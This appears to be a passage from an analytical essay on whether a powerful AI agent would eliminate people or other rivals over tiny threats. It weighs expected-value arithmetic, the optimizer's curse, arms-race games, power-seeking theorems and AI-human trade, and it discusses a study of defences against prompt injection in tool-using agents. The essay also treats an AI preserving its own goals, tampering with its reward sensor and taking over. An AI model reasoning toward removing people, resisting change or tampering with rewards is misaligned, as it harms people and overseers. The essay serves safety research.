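| Do nothing | 0 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| Remove the rival | 10^-8 | 0 | 10^-8 |
| Contain the rival | 10^-12 | 10^-9 | about 10^-9 |

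Containment is ten times better than removal on these numbers. It would be worse if removal used up less than a billionth, or if Soares is right that monitoring people is harder than getting rid of them. Neither he nor Christiano offers much evidence about how much either option would use up. Entering 0 for the loss remaining after removal also assumes that attacking the rival carries no risk.

### The worst-looking of many rivals

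Even a capable agent might make a thousandfold error, because it will rarely have just one possible rival. It may estimate how dangerous each of thousands of people, companies and programs is, then deal with the one that looks worst. An agent that chooses this way should expect to have overestimated that rival's danger, even if its estimates as a whole are no more often too high than too low.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this problem for decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. According to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the disappointment with 30 options is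 about twice the standard deviation.

With tiny probabilities, errors are more likely to be multiples. Suppose that every potential rival has a true chance of 1 in a billion of stopping the agent, and that the agent's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, in either direction. (More exactly, the error in the base-10 logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.)

| Number of potential rivals | Average error of the highest estimate, in standard deviations | Typical highest threat estimate |
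|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 in a billion |
| 30 | 2.04 | 110 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1,700 in a billion |

With 1,000 candidates, the highest estimate is about 1,700 times too high, which puts it above the 1 in a million that made removal look well worthwhile. The agent would put about 160 of the 1,000 above the threshold of 1 in 100 million and would have a reason to remove all of them.

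The curse weakens when the options differ in true value. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the average disappointment with three options falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. If one rival is far more dangerous than the rest, the agent will usually identify it and won't overestimate the danger by much.

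Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* uses boxes of gold coins to show how this can change a choice. One box has a reliable label of 50. Nine others have labels that could be wrong by up to 19, and the highest of these is 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so someone who follows the labels and takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins instead of 50. The agent is most likely to overreact to the potential rivals it knows least about, because its estimates of them are like the labels on the nine boxes.

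How much the remedy helps the agent depends on the prior. Suppose the agent believes rivals' true risks cluster around 1 in a billion, typically within a factor of about three. A raw estimate of 1 in a million then shrinks to about 7 in a billion, and removal is no longer worthwhile. If the agent instead believes the risks typically fall within a factor of ten, the same estimate shrinks only to about 120 in a billion, and the agent still expects to gain twelve times what it gives up by removing the rival.

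The agent can learn something about this spread from its own estimates by using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper includes such an analysis. If a thousand estimates are no more scattered than noise alone would make them, the rivals probably don't differ much. A perfect Bayesian reasoner with a good prior would always avoid the curse. Writers who warn about superintelligence usually have a very good reasoner in mind, so this error is a better reason to worry about less capable agents.

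### When the risk model is wrong

The agent could also arrive at 1 in a million by reasoning that looks responsible. Suppose it has only one rival and a detailed model which puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

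P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In the example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is therefore 1 in a million, a thousand times the figure in the original calculation. Lowering that original figure to 1 in a trillion, or to the 10^-40 that a physicist cited in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gave for a black-hole disaster at a particle collider, would make almost no difference to the total risk, because the 1 in a million from a possible flaw would remain.

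A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not particularly pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe a safety analysis for an American collider, which put the danger at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to 0.3%. It did contain a flaw, which went unnoticed for five years while the collider was running. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. The corrected estimate was even lower. A smaller example is a mistake in Smith and Winkler's simulation, which led them to print 0.22 originally instead of 0.54.

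An agent that follows this advice would raise its threat estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million and remove the rival. Whether removal is a mistake depends mostly on P(X | not A), the chance that the rival would succeed if the model is flawed. Ord and his co-authors admit that people have very little idea what value to give this term, so the agent's value of 1 in 1,000 would be largely a guess. If the right value is 1 in a million, the total risk is only 2 in a billion, and the agent would lose five times as much by removing the rival as it would save.

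A better response is to look for a second argument. If the agent finds one that is independent of the first, also puts the risk at 1 in a billion and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the rival would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success when both are flawed, the floor drops to 1 in a billion and the total risk to about 2 in a billion, so the agent would leave the rival alone. The search is worthwhile only if the agent expects it to use up less than about 8 billionths of the goal's value, because that is all the agent gains by not removing the rival.

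Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove it won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reasoning gives a rival less protection, because the agent can easily see how people might stop it, by switching it off or building a competitor, and it may not think that sparing them is just as likely to help it. But its model of the removal could also be wrong, which could add a risk to removing them.

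Doubting the method doesn't change the answer much either. If there is a 90% chance that the agent should take the original 1 in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that 1 in a million is right, the average is still about 1 in 10 million. That is ten times the probability at which removing rivals becomes worthwhile. Allowing for a flawed model raises extremely low estimates. An agent that did this without also correcting for the optimizer's curse, which lowers estimates that stood out as high, would systematically exaggerate remote threats.

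### When the rival is afraid too

The rival's intentions may not be fixed, because the rival may be making the same calculation about the agent. This can turn a tiny threat into a large one. The economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

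Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, turn this into a model. Two players decide at the same time whether to arm. Each knows its own cost of arming, c, but not the other's. Being unarmed against an armed rival costs d, which is more than anyone's cost of arming, and being the only one armed brings a small gain, μ (mu). A player's payoffs are:

| | Rival arms | Rival doesn't arm |
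|---|---|---|
| Player arms | −c | μ − c |
| Player doesn't arm | −d | 0 |

Nearly all players like it best when nobody arms. The exceptions are hostile players whose cost is below μ, since they prefer to arm whatever the rival does. If p is the chance that the rival arms, a player will arm when

c < (1 − p) × μ + p × d

Suppose that d is 10, that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, and that μ is 8 millionths, so that only one player in a million is hostile. Those players will certainly arm. Knowing this, players with a cost slightly above μ will arm in self-defence. That raises p, which gives players with slightly higher costs a reason to arm, and so on:

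| Rounds of this reasoning | Chance that a player arms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 30 | 1 in 250 |
| 40 | 1 in 27 |
| 50 | 35% |
| 55 | certain |

Both players are certain to arm, even though each was almost sure that the other was peaceful. They do so without misjudging a probability or giving one too much weight. Each player's initial threat estimate was too low because it left out what the rival would do out of fear.

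The reasoning reaches every player only if enough players have low costs. Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that, for every cost c, the share of players with a cost below c is at least c/d. Suppose instead that low costs are rarer, with that share equal to (c/8)^2 and μ adjusted to keep one player in a million hostile. The process then stops almost immediately, and the chance that a player arms can stay close to 1 in a million, though both could still arm if each expected the other to. The process also can't start if both sides know one player's true preferences, so an agent might gain more from letting a rival inspect its motives than from reducing an already tiny chance of hostility.

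Talking seems unlikely to help, because everyone wants the rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound friendly. But Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which it does. Before deciding, each player says either "Dove" or "Hawk":

| Type of player | Says | If the rival says Dove | If the rival says Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs) | Dove | arms | arms |
| Fairly tough (slightly higher costs) | Hawk | arms | doesn't arm |
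| Normal (all other costs) | Dove | doesn't arm | arms |

The fairly tough players care most about matching what the rival does. They say "Hawk" because, although it makes the rival more likely to arm, it removes any doubt about what will happen next. A normal player who hears "Dove" then knows that the rival is either normal or one of the few who are very tough. With the fairly tough players ruled out, fear of the very tough no longer spreads to the normal players. In the example with one hostile player in a million, solving the model's equations gives about 0.2% very tough players and 0.05% fairly tough ones. Two players then leave each other unarmed about 99.5% of the time, whereas without talk they never would.

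Some normal players still get hurt, because very tough players say "Dove" and arm anyway. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 with no intention of respecting it. Communication works only if hostile players are rare enough and the players take the messages seriously, since there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages.

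These results are about building weapons, which leaves the other side able to respond. Baliga and Sjöström warn that the results don't apply to starting a war if striking first brings a large advantage. In that case μ is large, most players would rather strike even a peaceful rival, and exchanging messages can't reassure anyone. An agent that could permanently remove its rival in a single move might well be in that position.

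## The case that remote threats rarely justify removing anyone

The case for removing a rival that posed a one-in-a-million threat rested partly on the assumption that the attack couldn't fail, which critics question. They also doubt that most goals would give an agent enough reason to attack anyone, and some think it would do better by trading with its rivals. Some of these objections apply only while the rivals can still hurt the agent, but others apply however strong it becomes.

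### An attack can go wrong

Keep the goal's value at 1, the threat estimate at 1 in a million and the cost of removal at 1 in 100 million. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the attempt fails and ruins the goal, perhaps because the rival survives and retaliates. The agent compares

expected loss if it leaves the rival alone = 0.000001

expected loss if it attacks = 0.0001 + 0.00000001 = 0.00010001

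Attacking is now about a hundred times worse than doing nothing. It would be worthwhile only if the chance of ruin were below 0.99 in a million.

An attack could plausibly carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the agent's goal. Ord and his co-authors' advice to allow for flawed models applies to plans of attack as well as to threat estimates. If a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resting on a serious mistake, and a tenth of such mistakes would be ruinous, the chance of ruin is 1 in 10,000. An agent that raised its threat estimate to 1 in a million by allowing for flawed models can't consistently ignore the same kind of error in its plan. The risk also adds up over many rivals. If the agent attacked the 160 or so harmless rivals whose threat it overestimated in the optimizer's curse example, with a separate 1 in 10,000 risk each time, the total chance of ruining its goal would be about 1.6%.

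As the agent becomes more powerful, its attacks become safer:

| Chance that the attack ruins the goal | Expected loss from attacking | Compared with leaving the rival alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 in a million | 100 times worse |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 in a million | 10 times worse |
| 1 in a million | 1.01 in a million | slightly worse |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.11 in a million | 9 times better |
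| 1 in a billion | 0.011 in a million | 91 times better |

The table holds the threat fixed at 1 in a million, but a more powerful agent is harder to stop, so the threat should shrink as its power grows. If the threat and the chance of ruin both fell a hundredfold, attacking would still be about a hundred times worse than not attacking. Growing power therefore strengthens the case for an attack only if it reduces the risk of attacking faster than it reduces the threat from rivals. This could happen if the rivals might build a second superintelligence, because the first one's lead over people would protect it much less against an equal.

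The best objection to this calculation is that the agent can wait. Suppose the threat from the rival is spread evenly over a century, and in a year the agent will be strong enough to attack without risk. Waiting adds a 1 in 100 million risk from the rival but avoids the 1 in 10,000 risk of attacking now. The agent would then attack after a year, unless the rival had also become stronger.

This reply can apply even to an agent stronger than its rivals, but only if those rivals could do it some harm. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) distinguish AIs that people can reliably control, AIs for which all-out conflict would be risky, and "high-power" AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. An AI in the last group might face no risk from attacking.

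### What an agent with unknown goals would choose

Bostrom claims that eliminating potential threats would help an agent with almost any goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this kind of claim by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are completely unknown. For each way the world might turn out, he draws a random number for how much the agent likes it, without favouring any outcome. He then asks what the agent would choose if it maximised expected utility.

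The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options with different expected consequences. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi could take a break to repurpose the atoms in people's bodies, but it might prefer not to interrupt its calculations. Earlier models often ruled out this preference by having the agent care only about the final result.

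Gallow finds that some choices are more likely than others when there are more than two options, or when one choice leads to another. The agent tends to favour options that leave less to chance. An uncertain option's value is an average over many possible outcomes, so it is usually middling, whereas a guaranteed outcome can be very good or very bad and so is more likely to be the best option.

The agent also tends to favour options that give it more choices later. Suppose it sees a different prize each day for 100 days and can take only one. If its desires are random, the first prize has a 1 in 100 chance of being its favourite, so it will almost certainly wait.

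Finally, the agent tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will later choose between A and B, but would certainly choose A if it changed its desires now. Keeping its desires lets it pick whichever it currently prefers. If it may also like or dislike the change itself, it has three outcomes to compare: A with its desires changed, and A or B with them kept. If the values of all three are drawn from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

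Gallow doubts that these tendencies point towards eliminating humans. The outcome of an attack may depend on how people respond, so attacking could leave more to chance. Other agents also tend to force an agent to make decisions, so a world without them might offer it fewer choices. A liking for choices can even lead an agent to risk its survival. If each round of Russian roulette that it survives brings another choice, while playing safe ends the game, the agent is more likely to play. A desire to stay as it is gives the agent reasons both for and against eliminating people, because they might threaten its desires in some ways and help to satisfy them in others.

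This is a good objection to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but it isn't very reassuring. If attacking and not attacking were the only options, an agent with random desires would attack half the time. Gallow also proves that with n options, each has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being chosen. That minimum is 25% for three options but only about 1 in 500,000 for twenty, so it tells us little about how likely an attack would be in a realistic situation. He concludes that people need evidence about what future AIs will want.

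Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who think AI may well destroy humanity, accept that some of the traditional arguments may fail if nothing is known about an AI's goals, so they assume more about its surroundings. They argue that if people constantly destroy and replace AIs, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals, a desire for power or survival is more likely to end in catastrophe. That is plausible, but people would no longer be a remote threat in such a world. The argument supports removing a rival that is actually dangerous, not one with a one-in-a-million chance of interfering.

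### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

An agent might not try to remove its rivals even if doing so would be useful. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Some people reply that for a superintelligence, the drawbacks of acquiring resources would be so small that it would have no reason to hold back. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires. This seems only half right, because the drawbacks also depend on the agent's abilities, which affect how many hours a task takes, however much the agent minds spending each hour.

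Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

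Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AIs would seek power. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a superintelligent agent divides resources among regions of the universe. If it is indifferent to what happens in a region, it is willing to drain that region's resources, and it prefers to do so when it can use them better elsewhere. Thorstad argues that such theorems fall short. Some show only that agents would keep their options open or avoid being shut down. Many describe agents that are somehow clever enough to overpower humanity but have too little moral understanding or motivation to respond to reasons against doing so. The theorems also assume little about the designers, who will presumably use some judgement and may find easy fixes for some of the problems.

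Very little concern for others would be enough to stop an agent from removing a remote threat. In the original example, where the attack was safe, removing the rival saved just under a millionth of the goal's value. An agent that valued the rival's survival at a millionth of the goal's value would leave the rival alone, however powerful the agent was.

The strongest answer is that an AI might not care about humans at all, as Soares assumes. Thorstad replies that his opponents have to show this rather than assume it, and notes that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. But an agent can know that people consider something wrong without being motivated to avoid it, and Thorstad accepts that someone could argue for this. He is right that the theorems don't prove the danger, but a developer deciding whether to build such an agent would still want positive evidence that it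 cared about humans.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that reasons for action depend on a comparison. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, then on the account he favours, an agent has a reason to do one thing rather than another only if the first makes its goal more likely than the second does. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but this isn't alarming because an agent will rarely have only those two options. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be alarming, but many goals don't provide it. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner store is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

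By the same reasoning, removing a rival may be better than doing nothing but no better than locking the door. A defender of Bostrom could answer that extreme measures nearly always help a little. For example, with a million dollars, the buyer could pay the owner to open the store if it were shut. Sharadin thinks any such reasons for dangerous actions are likely to be extremely weak. An agent with other uses for its time would then leave the rival alone, but an agent with a single goal and nothing to lose might not.

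### Goals with a time limit

The words "right now" also matter in the gum example, because acquiring a million dollars takes time. Gallow similarly imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would just delay the delivery.

But after delivering the milk, the agent may still be uncertain whether it did. Suppose an immediate delivery is worth 1, and its value halves with every hour of delay. An hour after the order, the agent assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability to having delivered nothing. If it did deliver nothing, delivering now would be worth 0.5, so removing the doubt is worth up to 0.0005. After 20 hours, removing the same doubt is worth up to about a billionth. Since late milk is always better than no milk, an agent with nothing else to do could still fall into over-verification.

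If an agent's goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, it has no reason to check the delivery after the time is up, because it can no longer correct a mistake. It also has to worry only about rivals who could interfere within those ten minutes. Both points hold however powerful the agent is. It might still treat anyone in its way harshly before the deadline, since it doesn't care what happens afterwards.

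A goal that repeats, such as making ten million paperclips every year, also gives an agent a reason not to keep checking its work forever. Suppose each of the next 1,000 yearly quotas is worth 1, and after many recounts the agent sees a one-in-a-billion chance that it missed this year's. Seizing the world's energy to recount once more would gain it at most a billionth of a quota. If doing so had a one-in-a-million chance of provoking people to stop production for good, the agent would lose about a thousandth of a quota on average, a million times what it could gain. Unlike the argument about deadlines, this argument depends on people or something else still being able to disrupt production.

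A repeated goal gives the agent more reason to remove a rival, though, because it has a long future to protect. Suppose the rival has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending production permanently, and attacking it has a single 1 in 10,000 chance of doing the same at the start:

| Years the goal lasts | Quotas lost on average if the agent leaves the rival alone | Quotas lost on average if it attacks |
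|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The attack becomes worthwhile when the goal lasts longer than about 200 years. So repetition deals well with the worry about endless recounting, but not with the worry about rivals unless the agent also discounts the distant future.

Developers may also be unable to choose an AI's goals this precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's real preferences to be very different from the ones it seems to have in the lab. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, find it hard to imagine a language model consuming the world to recount paperclips, because such models learned largely by imitating people. But they warn that reasoning models also learn by optimising for correct answers, which could make them less like people.

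### Why states do not usually destroy each other

An agent may have conflicts with its rivals without wanting to destroy them. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) uses this point against Cappelen and his co-authors, who had argued that AIs would form goals that conflict with human ones. States plan for the long term, put some people's welfare above others' and often come into serious conflict, but Svarc doesn't think this alone is a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Anyone who thinks it is would have to explain how that would happen, for example by describing the weapons and the people in charge of them.

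Wanting power also doesn't imply wanting unlimited power. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more isn't always better for him. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, pursuing power is an AI's best chance of getting what it wants overall, even if this destroys humanity.

In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with the general point but think AIs differ from states. States keep the peace partly because each fears the damage the others could do. Such deterrence requires roughly comparable power, so people might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues are also considering a period of thousands of years, in which states might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

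The first point is a serious problem for the comparison, because if states refrain from destroying each other only out of fear of retaliation, their restraint gives us little reason to expect the same from an agent that has nothing to fear. Svarc can still say that states have other reasons for restraint. An AI might likewise want to defer to people, avoid violence or respect certain procedures, whatever the balance of power. But Svarc's comparison, like Thorstad's argument, leaves open whether an AI would have such reasons.

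On the second point, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 26% over 3,000 years.

### Trade as an alternative to a first strike

Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs and people may well end up in conflict, and they ask how the law could change the incentives. They treat the AIs as one player and humanity as another. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. In the table, the AIs' payoff comes first:

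| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they left each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think current law encourages this dilemma because it treats an AI as its owner's property. A company will want to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals don't match the company's, and the AI will want to prevent that.

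Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might seem to help. In a second version of the game, people keep AIs working for them but treat them somewhat better. If the AIs obey, they get 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AIs prefer this to fighting, which would get them 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the AIs alone, which would get them 3,000.

This peace is fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 of that to stop them from fighting. That would leave people with less than 3,000, so they would no longer want the arrangement. Such rights are also not credible, because everything the AIs gain comes at people's expense. If people expect AIs to become stronger, they have a reason to break their promise and attack while they still can. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the historian who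 blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, since after a breach nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and the gains could become enormous over time. A side that attacked first would lose its gains from all future exchanges.

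To see how much trade is needed, suppose that it adds T to each side's payoff, but only if neither attacks. Leaving a peaceful opponent alone is then worth 3,000 + T, which is better than the 5,000 from attacking once T is above 2,000. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If p is the chance that the other side is peaceful, staying peaceful is better when

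p > 1,000 / (T − 1,000)

With T at 3,000, each side has to be more than 50% sure that the other is peaceful, but with T at 101,000, 1% is enough. Trade can therefore make peace possible with much less trust, but it doesn't guarantee peace. Salib and Goldstein say that the outcome will depend on what each side expects the other to do, so the kind of mutual fear in Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model could still lead to war. Trade also weakens the Thucydides trap but may not remove it, because people would have to believe that the AIs will still want to trade when they are stronger.

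These payoffs give an agent a far stronger temptation to remove its rival than a remote threat would. If removing a rival would save only a millionth of the value of an agent's goal, and trade with that rival were worth more than that, the agent would lose by removing it, even if the attack were certain to succeed. This holds even if the agent is stronger than its rival, as long as the rival has something to offer.

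Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a high-power AI might need nothing from people, but they argue that comparative advantage could keep people useful for longer than many expect. Even an AI that is better than people at every task can gain from trade by leaving some tasks to them, if its own time is worth more elsewhere. The best objection is that this trade would have to be worth more to the AI than what it could make from the energy and land that people use. If it were worth less, an AI that had nothing to fear from an attack and didn't care about people would have a reason to remove them even if they posed no threat.

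## Designing how an agent weighs rare dangers

Whether an agent leaves its rivals alone has depended so far on what it happens to believe and want. Some researchers would rather have designers choose how an agent treats rare dangers. Designers could train it to believe something that makes it behave well, but *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) warns against giving false beliefs to a capable learner. To stop an AI from replacing humanity with beings that are better at turning resources into happiness, for instance, designers might train it to believe that humans are worth more than any number of such beings. The AI may discover that this belief is false if evidence can change it, and if evidence can't, the belief will distort its other beliefs. For example, the AI might decide that people are valuable because of their human DNA, and replace them with mindless creatures that share it.

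Designers could instead leave the agent's beliefs alone and change how it acts on them.

### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent of this kind. Like AIXI, it spreads its prior over a very large set of world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that would follow from any course of action. It updates by Bayes' rule, and then does the following at each step:

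1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a chosen share β (beta), such as 95%.
2. For each plan, it works out the expected reward under every model it has kept and notes the lowest figure. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of its mentor at random, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and works out what the mentor would earn. If this beats the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero, the mentor chooses the next action.

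The mentor can be a person or a program that people already trust. For example, suppose the agent has four world-models and two methods of doing its job, with rewards between 0 and 1:

| World-model | Posterior probability | Usual method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 9% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 1% | 0.5 | 0 |

The new method has the higher expected reward, at about 0.81 against 0.59. With β at 85%, the agent keeps only A and B and also chooses the new method. With β at 95%, it keeps C as well and chooses the usual method, which scores 0.5 against 0.3 for the new one. The agent then plans as though C were certain whenever C is the worst case, but it ignores D. Cohen and Hutter deliberately have the agent ignore some models, citing experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the worst conceivable outcome did more harm than good.

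Their main safety result is about events that have never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause such an event unless the mentor has already caused it, even if the agent's designers couldn't have described the event in advance. The proof uses a world-model that matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then gives no reward forever. The dogmatic prior relies on the same threat, but here the threat needs only a tiny probability. Until the event happens, no evidence can favour the truth over this model. As long as the agent keeps the model, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

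If w is the prior probability of that threatening model, then

chance that the agent causes the event first ≤ (1 − β) / w

If w is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with a better idea of the world. If this raised w to one in a thousand, a β of 99.999% would be enough.

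Such an agent can still be useful. In the long run, it earns at least as much as its mentor and almost never has to ask. In one example it does better than the mentor, who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

Pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with the camera that reads its reward. An ordinary agent gains from testing whether its reward depends only on the camera's reading. A pessimistic agent that kept both hypotheses would judge the test by the less favourable one, under which tampering achieves nothing and annoys the operators. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument.

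Nobody could compute the agent's beliefs over so large a set of models, and the performance results don't establish how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor. The proof of the guarantee also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that checking for the event takes no more computing power than those models allow. The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of the event, so the agent may repeat a harmful act that its mentor has already committed.

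In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said he was having trouble getting a practical version to work. He would prefer that nobody used his suggestions and that developers stuck to imitation learning, in which an AI predicts what a person would do and does that. No human has ever taken over the world, so an AI that did so would be imitating people very badly.

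Quantilization is a compromise in which the AI imitates a person only at their best, say in the top 20% of cases. The stricter the cut-off, the more the result depends on tiny probabilities. An imitator can't completely rule out actions that no person would take, and might give each of them a one-in-a-million chance. Cohen points out that if the AI selects the best trillionth of cases, those actions are as available to it as the ones a person would choose.

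### A limit on the worst outcomes

A pessimistic agent either ignores an unfavourable hypothesis or can let it decide everything. Designers could instead limit how bad the worst outcomes may be on average. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes beyond a chosen percentile. Suppose each of two plans has 100 equally likely outcomes. The steady plan always costs 2, while the risky plan costs 100 in one case and nothing in the others:

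| | Average cost | Average of the worst 5 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | 2 | 2 |
| Risky plan | 1 | 20 |

A risk-neutral agent chooses the risky plan, but one that must keep the average of its worst 5% of outcomes below 10 has to choose the steady plan.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 5% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If a plan has a probability p below 5% of losing L, and otherwise loses nothing, its CVaR is pL divided by 0.05, or 20 times the expected loss. The factor is the same whether p is 1 in 100 or 1 in a trillion. An agent with a limit on CVaR therefore still takes remote dangers into account, and a large enough loss will break the limit however unlikely it is.

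Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a similar limit to language models that carry out tasks in several steps with outside tools. Each task starts with a fixed risk budget. Before a step, the system generates several possible outputs, scores how harmful each would be, and averages the worst scores. It gives the most weight to the very worst, whereas CVaR would weight them equally. If the result is within the remaining budget, the system takes the step and subtracts its estimated risk. Otherwise, it tries a different action, and after a few failures it gives a fixed safe answer and stops. Because all the steps share one budget, small risks can't add up unnoticed as they can under a separate threshold for each step.

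They tested the system on Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using attacks that try to make the model follow malicious instructions. The figures are the average share of attacks that succeeded:

| Where the instructions were | No defence | Best other defence | Tail-risk budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| In material the model read while working | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |

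The models succeeded at ordinary tasks about as often with the budget (63.6%) as without any defence (61.8%). The safety improvements are substantial, though smaller than Pan and colleagues say. In their text, they report average improvements of 48% and 70% over no defence, but the figures in the table work out to reductions of 41% and 39%.

They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. With the full system, attacks in the user's request succeeded against GPT-5.2 48% of the time. This rose to 63% without the extra weight on the very worst scores, and to 78% when the system used the average of all the scores, which supports focusing on the worst scores. However, attacks succeeded 81% of the time without the budget, compared with 70% with no defence at all, so something else in the system may make the model more vulnerable.

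Attacks that work half the time are not rare dangers. The method is poorly suited to rare dangers because a budget can limit only the risks that the sampling finds. If the method drew 20 possible outputs before each step, it would have only a 0.2% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 times.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare three bets that are all worth about 4.5 on average:

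| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1 in 2 | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| Bet B | 1 in 2 | 1,000,010 | 1,000,001 | −1,000,001 |
| Bet C | 1 in a million | 5,500,000 | 1 | −1 |

Nearly everyone would see these as very different bets. CVaR, in the last column, is the same for A and C and different only for B, even though C almost always loses. So designers have to decide which features of a gamble matter, as well as how cautious the agent should be.

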